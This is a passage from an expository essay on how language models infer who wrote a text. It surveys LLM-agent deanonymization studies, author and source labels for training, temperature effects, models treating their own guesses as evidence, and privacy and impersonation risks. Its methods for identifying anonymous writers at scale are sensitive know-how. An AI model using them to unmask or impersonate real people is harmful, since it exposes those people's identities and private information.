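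In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI agent could identify 338 users of the forum Hacker News whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. They had a model summarize each user's posts, and removed names and other direct identifiers. An agent with web search then tried to find each person, at a cost of $1 to $4 per person. It correctly identified 226 of them (67%), and 90% of the names it proposed were right. The same method identified 9 of 33 scientists from partly redacted interviews about their work, with 2 apparent errors.

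Unlike a model predicting the next token, the agent could search the web. It also read a summary of the posts instead of the posts themselves, which removed most of the writer's style. The study is therefore good evidence of how identifiable people are from what they disclose, but much weaker evidence of what a model infers from prose alone.

### Style, subject and fame

Subject matter accounts for many of these successes. In *Claude Opus can now identify an author from their writing*, the technologist Ben Werdmüller describes how Opus 4.7 identified him from a few paragraphs. To explain its guess, it cited the text's themes, including the open social web as a movement. Few people write about that at length, and someone who knew the field might also have guessed him. The explanation may not be the real basis for the guess, though, since a model can recognize the style and then cite the topic.

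Lermen and colleagues' results suggest that identifying an author depends heavily on facts about the person's life. They built a second system that searches a fixed set of candidates, and tuned it so that 99% of the matches it proposed were correct. It matched 45.1% of Hacker News users to their LinkedIn profiles, which list careers, employers and places that also appear in the posts. It matched only 2.8% of Reddit users' accounts across different forums about films. The tasks differ in other ways, but film discussion evidently leaves far fewer clues.

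Models can still infer traits after the obvious facts are removed, but less accurately. Staab and colleagues ran the Reddit comments through a commercial tool that deletes details such as places, names, dates and ages, and GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to about 55%. Accuracy fell from 85% to 44% for the traits that the comments gave away most directly, but only from 69% to 62% for the hardest ones, though these last figures are rough because there were so few cases. The remaining clues included regional slang and indirect references. GPT-3.5's accuracy on gender was 90% for dating profiles and 80% for student essays about set topics, which leave less room for personal detail.

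Style does seem to contribute. Piper's results with unfamiliar genres are hard to explain by topic alone, unless the school essays reflected her later interests. In *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) gave a language model measurements of writing style to help it attribute news articles. They report high accuracy, particularly when the model could also consult a database. They then had the articles rewritten with the same meaning, which made them harder to attribute, so some of the evidence must have been in the wording.

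Fame matters because it raises the prior probability that a model assigns to an author. The essayist whom the GPT-4 base model recognized had written more than 11,000 comments on the forum. When the same user tried a comment by another person in that discussion, the model gave that person's name a probability of 6%. After the essayist's comment, it gave that name a probability of roughly 1 in 18,000, which is about 1,100 times lower. The second person's comment was therefore strong evidence of who wrote it, but the prior was so low that the model would still usually have named someone else. A high prior can also produce false matches. When one blogger gave Claude Opus their own most-read post, it confidently attributed the post to Piper.

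Successes are also more likely to reach the public, because a writer whom the model fails to recognize has little reason to post about it. The *'truesight (stylometry)' directory*, an online list named after a slang term for this ability, includes several reports from 2026 of Opus 4.7 identifying people. An informal test of GPT-3 avoided some of this bias by using new tweets from random accounts with over 10,000 followers. With a rough adjustment for tweets that mentioned the writer's name or organization, the right author was among the model's top three guesses about 10% of the time. That is far better than chance for so little text, but much lower than the anecdotes suggest. Much stronger models have appeared since.

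### What models still miss

Models still struggle to identify all but the best-known writers from short texts. Stevens also tested Opus 4.7 on a post by another blogger, PhilH. The model named him from a long extract but not from a much shorter one. Personality is harder to infer than most demographic facts. When GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 estimated the five standard personality traits from Facebook updates, their estimates had an average correlation of 0.29 with people's own questionnaire answers, which corresponds to about 8% of the variation between people.

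Newer models are not always more forthcoming. In a comment on the LessWrong post *Claude doesn't know who you are*, one writer describes asking Opus 4.8 who had written an article of his. He needed four turns to persuade the model to guess, and his name was not among its first twenty guesses. Opus 4.7 named him immediately when given the same prompt. Yet Opus 4.8 had earlier identified him from 500 words of an upcoming post. An assistant's refusal or wrong answer may reflect its post-training, and the underlying network may still use what it has inferred about the writer.

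Base models reveal their inferences about an author in what they write, and those inferences can be strangely uneven. One user gave the GPT-4 base model a personal essay and let it continue as if on the same blog. It wrote a second post listing the supposed author's beliefs. Several were rare opinions that the user held but didn't think the essay had revealed. Others were wrong, and the list left out the user's main preoccupation at the time, AI and the long-term future.

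## What is lost when the author is not an explicit variable

Real models infer some facts about a writer and miss others, which is one reason to give them the author as an input. Even a perfect model, which computes the sum over authors exactly, loses something when the author is not an input. Critics of unlabelled training make several complaints, and some have much better answers than others.

### Too little evidence at the start

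At the beginning of a text, a model can only use its prior over authors. In the spelling example, author A wrote a fifth of the texts and prefers "colour", while author B prefers "color". The average extra loss from not knowing the author falls from 0.49 bits at the first spelling to 0.06 at the third, so not knowing the author matters little to someone who only wants to predict long texts.

The loss is more serious for someone who wants text by a particular author. Starting from an empty context, the ideal model writes as author A in one document out of five, so a user who can only generate documents and discard the wrong ones will need five attempts on average to get one by A. For an author who wrote one text in a million, the user would need about a million attempts. In practice, the user would write the first few lines in that author's manner and let the model continue.

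That works only if the model has learned to tell the authors apart. Andreas suggests that annotating even a few documents with their authors' beliefs and goals might help. In grammar induction, where a program learns syntax from raw sentences, just tens of annotated examples improve results dramatically.

### Control through the context

A user who sets the author by writing an opening passage can lose control in the same way, because any later text also shifts the posterior over authors. The Reddit-like sentences in the example from Castillo and colleagues could come from someone who doesn't want text in that style. For example, if a program asks for an encyclopedia entry and supplies a forum thread as source material, the thread is also evidence that a forum user is writing.

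Castillo and colleagues offer their example as an illustration and don't measure the effect. Andreas describes a TruthfulQA test whose results are consistent with it. With an ordinary prompt, models answered roughly 38% of the questions truthfully. After a prompt full of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience, the figure fell below 20%, although nothing in that prompt concerned the test questions.

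A longer prompt can make the model's inference about the author harder to shift. In the spelling example, each "colour" multiplies the odds on A by 19, and each "color" divides them by 19. Three uses of "colour" in the prompt raise the odds from 1 to 4 to about 1,700 to 1. If someone then adds two uses of "color", the odds fall to about 5 to 1, which still favours A. A third brings them back to 1 to 4. The prompt therefore protects the user only in proportion to the evidence it contains, and anyone who can add enough contrary text can outweigh it. An ideal model that has the author as an input has no posterior over authors to shift, so given A, it predicts "colour" with a probability of 95%, however often "color" has appeared.

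A trained network may not follow its label so strictly. Demski's essay *Taking LLMs Seriously (As Language Models)* considers a model whose topic label says "machines" while its context is about cake. The model might switch to machines or continue about cake. If every label in the training data was correct, the data contained no such conflicts, so training doesn't determine whether the model will follow the label or the context.

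### Low temperature and minority authors

Programs that generate text often sharpen the model's probabilities first. They raise each probability to the power $1/T$, where $T$ is the temperature, and rescale the results so that they add up to 1:

$$p_T(x \mid c) = \frac{p(x \mid c)^{1/T}}{\sum_{x'} p(x' \mid c)^{1/T}}$$

*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) explains that changing the temperature $T$ never changes which option is most likely, only how far it leads the others. As $T$ approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches one. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, is this limiting case.

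At a temperature of 0.5, the program squares the probabilities. The chance that the first spelling is "colour" then falls from 23% to

$$\frac{0.23^2}{0.23^2 + 0.77^2} = \frac{0.0529}{0.6458} = 0.082$$

or about 8%. The table shows what happens to documents in which the word occurs twice.

| Decoding | Both "colour" | One of each | Both "color" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 18.25% | 9.50% | 72.25% |
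| Temperature 0.5, token by token | 7.67% | 0.91% | 91.41% |
| Temperature 0.5, whole document | 5.95% | 0.81% | 93.24% |
| Greedy | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The two middle rows differ because sharpening each token in turn is not the same as sharpening the probabilities of complete texts, as *Long Horizon Temperature Scaling* (2023) points out. In both, A's habit becomes much rarer than A's share of the corpus. Under greedy decoding from an empty context, A never appears. But if the prompt contains one "colour", the most likely next spelling is also "colour", and greedy decoding produces that spelling from then on.

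American spelling is a concern in this respect, and *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) examines bias towards American English across the stages of building a language model. *Decoding and Diversity in Machine Translation* (2020) has the clearest measurement of what decoding does, from a German-to-English translation model. With ordinary sampling, the model produced 35% of the occurrences of "she" that it should have, but only 4% with beam search, which keeps several candidate translations and looks for the most probable one. Beam search also replaced "she" and "her" with male pronouns more often than sampling did, and never made the opposite substitution.

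The model was the same in both cases, so the decoding was at fault. The learned distribution still contains both the rarer pronoun and author A, and sampling at temperature 1 brings them back. However, *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) found no systematic effect of temperature on measured style in either of the languages it covers. Perhaps the models already wrote in one dominant style, which would leave little variation for a lower temperature to remove.

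Lowering the temperature improves the quality of the text but makes it less diverse, according to *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019). The gain in quality can be large. In *Transcendence* (2024), Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained small transformers on online chess games and capped the rating of the players in the training data. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500. The players made different mistakes, so a low temperature worked like a majority vote, in which the good move often won. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them, which Zhang and colleagues link to a lack of diversity in its data.

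A majority vote helps if the minority choices are mostly random errors. It does harm if those choices reflect a legitimate style, or if most authors share the same misconception. With an author label, the user wouldn't have to choose between reducing errors and keeping minority styles. If the label is A, the model predicts "colour" with a probability of 95%, and a temperature of 0.5 raises this to 99.7%, so low temperature exaggerates A's habits instead of removing them.

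### A model's own guesses as evidence

A model that imitates authors can go wrong because they often know things they don't write down. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model trains on records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not of what the expert knew. The model correctly learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize.

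Now the model has to choose a box itself. It picks one at random and adds the choice to its context. In the training data, anyone who opened that box knew the prize was there, so the model predicts with certainty that it will find the prize, even though the true probability is one half.

The mistake is to treat the model's own choice as an observation. When the expert opens a box, the location of the prize has caused the choice, and the choice is therefore evidence of the location. The location had no influence on the model's choice. An action that someone sets independently of its usual causes is called an intervention, and statisticians write it as $\mathrm{do}(a)$. If $\theta$ is the hidden fact, $a$ the action and $o$ what the model sees afterwards, the two ways of updating are:

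$$p(\theta \mid a, o) \propto p(\theta)\; p(a \mid \theta)\; p(o \mid \theta, a)$$

$$p(\theta \mid \mathrm{do}(a), o) \propto p(\theta)\; p(o \mid \theta, a)$$

The second formula omits $p(a \mid \theta)$, the factor that makes the action evidence about the hidden fact. The model can still learn from what it observes in the box.

Ortega and colleagues also simulated a game with five levers, one of which paid out more often than the others. In three published runs of 20 rounds, the model treated its own moves as observations. It tended to repeat them, and in two of the runs it settled on a wrong lever. In another three runs of the same length, it treated its moves as interventions, tried more levers, and ended up mostly on the best one each time. These six runs illustrate the problem but can't show how common it is.

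*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with text. A user asks a language model about a research paper, and the model, uncertain who wrote it, guesses "Maxwell". Once that guess is in the context, the model continues as if it were true, because people who name a paper's author have usually seen the paper.

When the hidden fact concerns only the text, a model can treat its own words as evidence without harm, and even needs to. After the ideal model writes "colour", it raises the probability of A and continues to write like A. It can't be wrong about the author, because there is no real one. If it treated the spelling as an intervention, A's probability would stay at 20% and each later spelling would still have a 23% chance of being "colour", so the model would again write like the average author.

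The harm arises when the hidden fact also determines something outside the text, such as what is in a box or who wrote a real paper. Even then, Ortega and colleagues expect little harm if the rest of the context reveals the fact. For example, a model that has the paper's title page in its context doesn't need to infer the author.

An author label wouldn't supply the missing fact, and it could make the error worse. A label for expert writers makes the model imitate people who checked their claims, even though it has checked nothing itself. Ortega and colleagues object similarly to asking a model for the actions that lead to a chosen goal, because the model treats the choice of goal as information about the world.

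Douglas and colleagues describe a related flaw, in which the model's first move depends on how other players would have continued. In their card game, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, a heart in the first round wins half the time whatever follows, and any other sequence loses. A model is trained on the games of players who choose at random, and a user asks it to play like a winner. Only a quarter of the random players who open with a diamond win, compared with half of those who open with a heart, so two thirds of the winners opened with a heart. The model does the same two times out of three. If it opened with a diamond, it would play two more and win every time, but it usually opens with a heart because the players it learned from rarely followed a first diamond with two more.

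Further training can correct both flaws. Ortega and colleagues propose letting the model act, then having an expert who knows the hidden fact show what they would have done at that point. Recorded text can't provide this, because its authors never responded to the model's mistakes. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeatedly retraining the model on its own actions and their results also works in the limit, without an expert. In the card game, each round of retraining doubles the odds of opening with a diamond, from 1:2 to 1:1, then to 2:1. Douglas and colleagues also confirmed the improvement with small models on simple games.

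Correcting these delusions requires training on the results of the model's actions. Ortega and colleagues warn that simply adding a model's text to the next training corpus will reinforce the delusions. Post-training often scores a model's own outputs and uses the scores to train it, so assistants may make this kind of error less often than base models.

### No single set of beliefs

If a user asks a model trained without author labels whether a claim is true, the probability of "yes" depends on how many of the likely authors would say yes at that point, and is not the model's own confidence in the claim. Andreas therefore objects to research that looks for beliefs in the model as a whole and tries to make them consistent.

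Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, write the same sum over possible sets of the writer's beliefs instead of over possible writers. One of their examples is "We swung our swords. That was ever so long ago", from a poem in the voice of the Viking hero Ragnar Loðbrók. One term in the sum covers Ragnar's beliefs, and another covers those of a Reddit user reviewing a coffee maker. Ragnar is more likely than the Reddit user to produce these lines, but that doesn't make his memories the model's beliefs.

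A model without beliefs of its own can still contain information about what sentences mean. Merrill and colleagues prove this first for speakers who choose at random among the sentences they believe. Sentence $x$ entails sentence $y$ if $y$ is true whenever $x$ is. For these speakers, entailment holds exactly when

$$p(xy) = p(xx)$$

where $xy$ is a text that begins with $x$ followed by $y$. Someone who has just said "John has three cats" is as likely to say "John has at least two cats" as to repeat the first sentence, because everyone who believes the first also believes the second. If some speakers believed only the first, $p(xy)$ would be lower than $p(xx)$. The test works because the sum includes speakers with many different beliefs.

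A more complicated equation covers speakers who try to be informative and brief. Both tests rely on how often people repeat a sentence, which they rarely do. Merrill and colleagues estimate that a count of sentences in a corpus would need about 10 billion of them to test entailment between four-word sentences, and about 10 million times as many for ten-word sentences. Simple models did better than chance on an artificial language with seven utterances, but the researchers doubt that current neural networks estimate the probabilities of such rare texts well enough. Even a perfect test would only identify which sentences follow from others, without determining which speakers are right.

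### Headers as makeshift labels

Demski argues that putting an author's name at the top of the prompt is not a full substitute for a separate author label, because a base model also infers things from the form of the header and from what it leaves out. A bare line that reads "Author: Jane Smith" might suggest a school essay, while "By Jane Smith" might suggest a newspaper. A user who meant to choose only the author has then also influenced the kind of document.

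Demski's main example is a request for news articles from 2030. A chat assistant might extrapolate from real news, borrow from science fiction or write whatever sounds plausible and helpful, and the user can't tell which. Explicit labels for the type of publication and the date would make the request clearer, but Demski admits that a model trained on such labels could still draw on science fiction, since its training data contains no news from 2030.

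Labels can also have the same side effects as headers. If most of the documents with author labels are academic papers, the presence of a label is evidence that a document is an academic paper. Specifying any author might then make the model write in an academic style.

Prompting nonetheless works quite well. In the TruthfulQA test Andreas describes, a prompt that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" raised the share of true answers from about 38% to 58%. Castillo and colleagues cite the AxBench comparison, in which simple prompts steered models better than direct changes to their internal state. A prompt can also describe a writer for whom no label exists. Even with the professor prompt, though, the model answered 42% of the questions falsely, and Andreas calls the search for good prompts one of the most mysterious and frustrating parts of the field.

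Larger models might interpret headers well enough to make added structure unnecessary, but a better predictor also draws inferences the user didn't intend. For example, if most pages that begin with a bare "Author:" line are school essays, an ideal predictor given that line will usually write a school essay.

### What scale changes

Larger networks and more training data bring a model closer to the sum over authors, which reduces the losses from falling short of it. A larger model can recognize a writer from fewer words and keep a long document more consistent with its opening. It may also estimate the probabilities of rare sentences well enough to make tests of entailment more practical. But no model, however large, can recover information that isn't in the context, so the loss of 0.49 bits at the first spelling remains.

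Scale also doesn't remove the losses that even an ideal model would have. An ideal model would still follow the context if it drifted towards Reddit-style text, drop minority authors under greedy decoding, and infer things from a header that were not intended. It would still have no single set of beliefs. Getting closer to the ideal can even make the answers worse. In the 2022 TruthfulQA tests, larger models gave more false answers than smaller ones with an ordinary prompt, perhaps because they had learned popular misconceptions more thoroughly.

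Douglas and colleagues argue that a larger model trained on more of the same data would still treat guesses as evidence, because the flaw comes from what the data leaves out. Correcting it requires training in which the model learns from the results of its own actions.

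## What a label can stand for: author, speaker, source or trait

A label removes uncertainty only about the property it records. If a model trains with web addresses as labels, a newspaper's address settles where a text appeared, but the model still has to infer which of the newspaper's writers produced it. For a source $s$, the sum over authors becomes

$$p(x \mid c, s) = \sum_a p(x \mid c, s, a)\; p(a \mid c, s)$$

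The sum now covers only people who write for that source. An author label leaves a similar sum over the places where the author publishes.

### Nine kinds of label

In a hypothetical example, Jane Smith, a physician, wrote "Most people over fifty do not get enough magnesium" for a newspaper's website in March 2019. Each label in the table specifies something different about this sentence.

| Label | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
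|---|---|---|
| Named author (Jane Smith) | The person, with her training and habits | The year, whether this is a column or a lecture, and which Jane Smith |
| Anonymous ID (writer 4071) | That one person wrote this and every other text with the ID | Anything about the person that those texts don't reveal |
| Speaker of one turn (the guest in an interview) | Who is talking until the next turn | Who speaks next, and who edited the transcript |
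| Web domain (the newspaper's site) | House style and usual subjects | Which contributor wrote it, and whether it is news, opinion or advertising |
| Community (a forum for older runners) | Shared interests and slang | Which member is writing, and how much they know |
| Date (March 2019) | Which events and words were current | Who wrote it, and where |
| Topic (nutrition) | The subject | Whether a physician, a satirist or a seller of tablets wrote it |
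| Quality score (4 out of 5) | How educational a classifier judged the page | The author, the subject and whether the claim is true |
| Described persona (a cautious physician) | A few traits of the writer | Which of the many people who fit the description is writing |

An anonymous ID can give a model much of the information a name would, because the model learns what the ID means from the texts labeled with it. Gao and colleagues found that even scrambled domain names worked as well as real ones. A real name also connects the label to whatever the training text contains about that person, such as a biography or a rival's complaints.

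Some labels mix several properties. *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) divides a web address into the domain, which usually indicates format and quality, and the part after it, which usually indicates the topic. The second part can also reveal some of the text, as when the address of a crème brûlée recipe names the dish. The paper's quality score is a program's estimate of how a larger language model would rate the page's educational value.

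Developers can supply several labels at once. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on a large language model, describes prefixing each training text with a readable line that gives its content type, language, domain and source. Castillo and colleagues use 844 described features of the upcoming text and mark each one as present, absent or unstated. The unstated value makes it possible to leave a feature out of a request without asking for text that lacks it.

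Traits such as age or occupation describe groups. In *Large Human Language Models*, Soni, Schwartz and colleagues (2023) argue that a person is more than the groups they belong to. They prefer continuous measures to fixed categories, and want models to follow a writer's changing states as well as stable traits. In the work they review, training on both individual and group information helped with tasks about the person, such as assessing personality, but individual information alone worked better for tasks about a single document, such as detecting the writer's stance.

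### Quotation, ghostwriting and other hard cases

If a reporter quotes a sentence by Smith, the reporter is the article's author and Smith is the sentence's speaker. A label for the whole document can't represent this change of speaker. Castillo and colleagues instead label segments of roughly a hundred words and treat each turn of a conversation separately, but a short quotation is still smaller than a segment of ordinary text.

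In fiction, a novelist may give the magnesium sentence to a dishonest salesman. The novelist is then the author and the salesman is the speaker, and a model needs both labels to write the salesman's lines as this novelist would. Dialogue also makes the author harder to recognize. *Authorship identification under domain shift* (Wang, 2026), a survey of methods for identifying writers, describes a test on five contemporary English authors in which a program judged whether two texts had the same author. It was right 96% of the time when both texts were prose, and 77% when one was prose and the other a play.

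The right label for ghostwritten text depends on the label's purpose. The ghostwriter's name predicts the wording better, but a reader would ask for the name in the byline. If one ghostwriter writes all of Smith's columns, her byline at least refers to the same writer throughout the column, but a label that also covers the papers she wrote herself will stand for two people. Translated text also reflects two people, the original author and the translator. A well-known method that compares the frequencies of common words usually identifies a translated book's original author and misses the translator, so labeling both may be worthwhile.

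An encyclopedia page with fifty editors has no single author, so the site's name is probably a more useful label. How well an author's name fits edited text depends largely on how heavy the editing was. Wang reports that heavy rewriting by a language model lowered the accuracy of an authorship classifier on blogs by 66.5 percentage points, while a grammar corrector lowered it by 15 points.

Machine-written text might be labeled with the name of the program, the person who prompted it or the writer it imitates. Each label identifies something different, and putting a person's name on unedited machine text would teach the model being trained to attribute the program's habits to that person. Text often combines human and machine writing. When people revised a language model's draft, their edits made it measurably more like their unassisted writing, so the draft's style had not completely replaced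 their own.

### One vector per person or one per venue

Almost any large corpus will contain texts by people who write papers, blog posts and tweets. These people are a hard case for author vectors, which are lists of numbers that training adjusts until they help to predict an author's texts, and proposals for handling them differ. One is to use the same vector for everything a person writes and record the date and venue separately. A user could then keep the person fixed and have the model predict what that person would write in another year, even a future one.

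One researcher objected that their own papers, newsletter, forum posts, tweets and blog posts from the 1990s all differ in ways the author vector should capture. With a separate vector for each venue, the model could learn these differences directly, but it would have less text for each vector and no vector for Smith in a venue she has never used. A compromise is to keep one vector per person and combine it with the date to compute a vector for that person at that time. A writer's development is then a path through the space of vectors.

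Studies of authorship support parts of both positions. In one study, 21 undergraduates each wrote in six genres on six topics. According to Wang, a classifier trained on five of the genres identified the right student in the sixth 82% of the time, compared with about 5% for guessing. Some features of a person's writing evidently stay constant across genres, and a shared vector could represent them. Yet for nine authors who wrote in both classical and vernacular Chinese, classifiers trained on the classical texts did little better than chance on the vernacular ones. One writer's crime fiction also resembled other people's crime fiction and not his own literary criticism.

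Time has a similar effect. For six nineteenth-century French novelists, a classifier's average probability that two works had the same author was 0.949 when the works appeared within a year of each other and 0.811 when they appeared fifteen years apart. The linguist Andrea Nini accordingly defines a person's language as a series of grammars, one for each period.

Jack Grieve, another linguist, questions whether such methods detect personal language at all. He argues that they detect register (a variety of language suited to a situation), because people choose slightly different registers for the same task. Two columnists at one newspaper differed mainly because one told stories about past events and the other explained and argued. On this view, an author vector records a person's usual choices of register, and asking for a different register removes part of what it recorded.

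These results favour using one vector per person across all venues, with explicit labels for venue and date, provided the model can learn that some people change more than others between venues. Where venues differ as much as classical and vernacular Chinese, a separate vector for each venue may work almost as well.

### Labels that are not missing at random

Most web pages don't name their author, and the pages that do are unlike the rest. In *Taking LLMs Seriously (As Language Models)*, Demski therefore warns that author labels may also steer a model toward academic prose.

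The same problem can affect the label of one person. Suppose Smith has written 2 papers and 18 blog posts, and the corpus records her name on both papers and on only 2 of the posts. Papers are a tenth of her writing but half of the texts labelled with her name. Let $r = 1$ mean that the corpus records the author. For a whole text $x$,

$$p(x \mid a, r=1) = \frac{p(r=1 \mid x, a)\; p(x \mid a)}{p(r=1 \mid a)}$$

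For papers this gives $1 \times 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5$, so a model that learns perfectly from these labels will write a paper half the time when a user asks for Smith. Leaving the label out skews the output toward posts instead, because all 16 of her unlabelled texts are posts.

Statisticians classify missing labels by why they are missing. *Are labels informative in semi-supervised learning?* (2023) illustrates the categories with medical data. Labels are missing completely at random if the gaps have nothing to do with the data. They are missing at random if the observed data explain the gaps, as when doctors skip scans of poor quality. They are missing not at random in all other cases, as when doctors label sick patients first.

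This classification suits programs that infer a label from data, whereas a generator produces text from a label. If the chance that a name is recorded depends only on the kind of text, a program that guesses authors is unbiased, because $p(a \mid x, r=1) = p(a \mid x)$, but the generator is biased, as Smith's papers show. If the chance depends only on the author, perhaps because sites name their famous contributors, the generator is unbiased, but the guesser gives famous people too much probability.

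Deleting some labels at random doesn't solve the problem. Fan and colleagues remove 10% of their labels during training, but if a developer removed 10% of Smith's labels, papers would on average still be half of the documents labelled as Smith's. Fan and colleagues' own labels don't have this problem, because every page in their corpus has an address and a quality score. Adding a label for the type of document would help. If whether a document's author is recorded depends only on its type, then Smith's labelled blog posts are representative of the unlabelled ones.

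Demski suggests estimating the missing labels and the model's parameters together, with a method like the EM algorithm, which alternates between guessing the hidden values and refitting the model to those guesses. If this method attributed Smith's 16 unsigned posts to her, papers would again make up a tenth of her total. It would work best for writers who are easy to recognize, and might attribute less distinctive writers' posts to other people.

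Gaps in the labels can also be useful evidence. *Informative missingness and its implications in semi-supervised learning* (2025) explains that a classifier that models why labels are missing can sometimes make fewer errors than one trained on complete labels. But this advantage applies to inferring labels, and it depends on the developer knowing roughly how the gaps arose.

### Authors and their subjects

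Even complete and correct labels can mislead if each author writes about different things. Suppose Smith writes only about nutrition and uses "must" in 10% of her sentences, while Jones writes only about tax and uses it in 70%. Smith may dislike the word, or tax may involve more obligations. If Smith's dislike explains the difference, she would use "must" in 10% of sentences about tax; if the topic explains it, she would use it in 70%. Both explanations fit the corpus perfectly, so the training loss cannot distinguish them.

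A third author who wrote about both subjects would help. If that author used "must" in 10% of sentences on nutrition and 70% on tax, the subject would seem the more likely cause. That inference could still be wrong, because authors don't all respond to a subject in the same way. Wang describes two Greek journalists, one of whom wrote longer sentences than the other about culture but shorter ones about politics.

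Altakrori, Cheung and Fung (2021), in *The Topic Confusion Task*, write the probability of an author with a term for the author's choice of topic $t$:

$$p(a \mid x) \propto p(a) \sum_t p(t \mid a)\; p(x \mid a, t)$$

A classifier can score well by learning only $p(t \mid a)$, the probability that author $a$ writes about topic $t$. One test for this divided Guardian columnists into two groups. One group's training articles were all on one topic and the other group's on another, and the test articles swapped the topics. A classifier that relies on topic will choose someone from the wrong group, while one that only confuses similar styles will often choose someone from the right group. The pretrained language models BERT and RoBERTa did badly on this test, worse than simple counts of word sequences. Features based on grammar were the least affected by the swap.

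The effect can be large. In one experiment that Wang describes, researchers swapped the fictional worlds that fan-fiction authors wrote about, and a simple classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 44.6%. *Same Author or Just Same Topic?* (Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen, 2022) examines the same problem in Reddit comments. A model that judged whether two comments had the same author scored 0.79 (0.5 is guessing) when the different-author pairs could come from anywhere. It scored 0.58 when both comments in each of those pairs came from the same conversation. Training on pairs from the same conversation made the model's measure of style less dependent on content.

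Topic is still a fair clue to who wrote a text, as *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?* (2023) notes. It becomes a problem when a user sets the label and asks for something new. Asking the model to write as Smith about tax is an intervention on the topic, in the sense used in the prize-box example, and none of her observed texts are about tax. Some researchers therefore try to separate style from topic within the network. *Explainable Disentangled Representation Learning for Generalizable Authorship Attribution* (2026) trains one encoder for style and another for content, and adds a component that pushes them to be independent.

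### Checking labels with Bayes' rule

Demski proposes a test of whether a model uses a label properly. The user asks for a text by a given author, then asks the same model who wrote it. The model's answers should match the posterior that Bayes' rule gives from the prior and the probability that the model writes that text under each label. Demski calls this property invertibility and would penalize any mismatch during training.

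The rule doesn't require the model to name the requested author every time. In the spelling example, if a user requests a text by A in which the word occurs once, the ideal model will give A a probability of 83% after reading "colour" and 1% after reading "color". Since A writes "colour" 95% of the time, the average probability given to A is 79%. Suppose a real model also gives A 83% for "colour", but writes that spelling only 70% of the time when asked for A. By Bayes' rule, the probability based on the model's own writing should be only 78%. The model recognizes A's habit better than it imitates it, and the penalty would push it to write "colour" more often when asked for A.

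Demski's motivating case is a brother who gave Claude examples of his emails so that it could copy his style. Claude summarized them as clear, concise and professional, and the emails it then wrote sounded like Spock. The test should catch this failure, because the summary did not make the original emails likely. Wang reports a related result using a separate classifier, which identified French literary authors with 97% accuracy but was 66% accurate on language models' imitations of them. For imitations of Proust, its accuracy was 84% with one model and 49% with another.

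A reader of the essay objected that a model can't be expected to recover a date from a text that gives only "Saturday" and the moon's last quarter. That is a good objection to a test that accepts only the original label. Under Bayes' rule, though, the model only needs to spread its probability over the dates that fit the description, and there are one or two of those a year.

A more serious weakness is that a model can pass the test while being consistently wrong. If it has learned from skewed labels that Smith mostly writes papers, it will produce a paper under her name and then attribute the paper to her. It could also pass by writing about nutrition whenever a user asks for Smith. Demski accepts that the test doesn't guarantee accuracy, so it needs to be combined with a check against real texts, preferably on subjects new to the author.

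### Combining several labels

A user may want Smith's writing from a particular year. $p(x \mid \text{author})$ and $p(x \mid \text{date})$ alone don't determine $p(x \mid \text{author, date})$. Suppose there are equal numbers of texts from 2000 and 2020, and Smith and Jones each wrote half of the texts from each year. The table gives two possibilities for how often each of them wrote "e-mail" with a hyphen in each year.

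| Author and year | History 1 | History 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Smith, 2000 | 50% | 100% |
| Smith, 2020 | 50% | 0% |
| Jones, 2000 | 50% | 0% |
| Jones, 2020 | 50% | 100% |

In both histories, each author uses the hyphen half the time overall, and so do each year's texts. A model that learned from only one label at a time can't tell whether Smith dropped the hyphen or never had a fixed habit.

Demski mentions naive Bayes as a rough way to combine the two. It assumes that once the text is known, the author and date give no further information about each other:

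$$p(x \mid a, d) \propto \frac{p(x \mid a)\; p(x \mid d)}{p(x)}$$

The formula gives 50% for the hyphen in every case, which is wrong throughout the second history. It also counts the same evidence twice when labels overlap. If author A is the only writer on a site and publishes nowhere else, the author and site labels mean the same thing, so the probability of "colour" should stay at 95% when a user sets both, but the formula raises it to 99.9%.

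Demski therefore recommends training on many combinations of labels, so that the model learns how they interact. But the number of combinations grows quickly. Fan and colleagues' 24 topics and 24 formats already make 576 pairs, and with a million authors most combinations would have no text, which brings back the problem of Smith writing about tax. More labels may also add little if they overlap. Web addresses and detailed quality scores each helped Fan and colleagues' model learn faster. Supplying both sped up learning early on, but the advantage faded as training continued, perhaps because an address already indicates quality.

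### Privacy and impersonation

Author labels make it easier to study or imitate a particular person, and replacing names with numbers offers limited protection. In an experiment that Wang cites, a program given three posts by an anonymous blogger ranked the right person first among 100,000 in 20% of cases. Soni and colleagues warn that models of individual authors could expose private information, support profiling and stereotyping, or direct content at people in the training set without their knowledge. They call for consent and strict licensing, and note that protections such as the EU's data protection law don't apply everywhere.

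A model that passes the consistency test for a living writer could also impersonate that writer well. Demski suggests training the model to anonymize text on request, rewriting it until the model can no longer infer the author. Wang reports that guided rewriting of this kind reduced a classifier's score on ten bloggers from 66 to 26 out of 100, while ordinary paraphrase reduced it to 37. Rewriting a training corpus this way would also remove much of the style that an author label is supposed to predict.

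## Models conditioned on individual authors and speakers

After deciding what counts as one author, a developer must choose how to represent that author to the network. Researchers have tried a learned vector for each author, a tag in the text, and the author's earlier writings. These methods differ in the resources they require and, above all, in how they handle a writer who wasn't in the training data.

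### Vectors, tags and earlier writings

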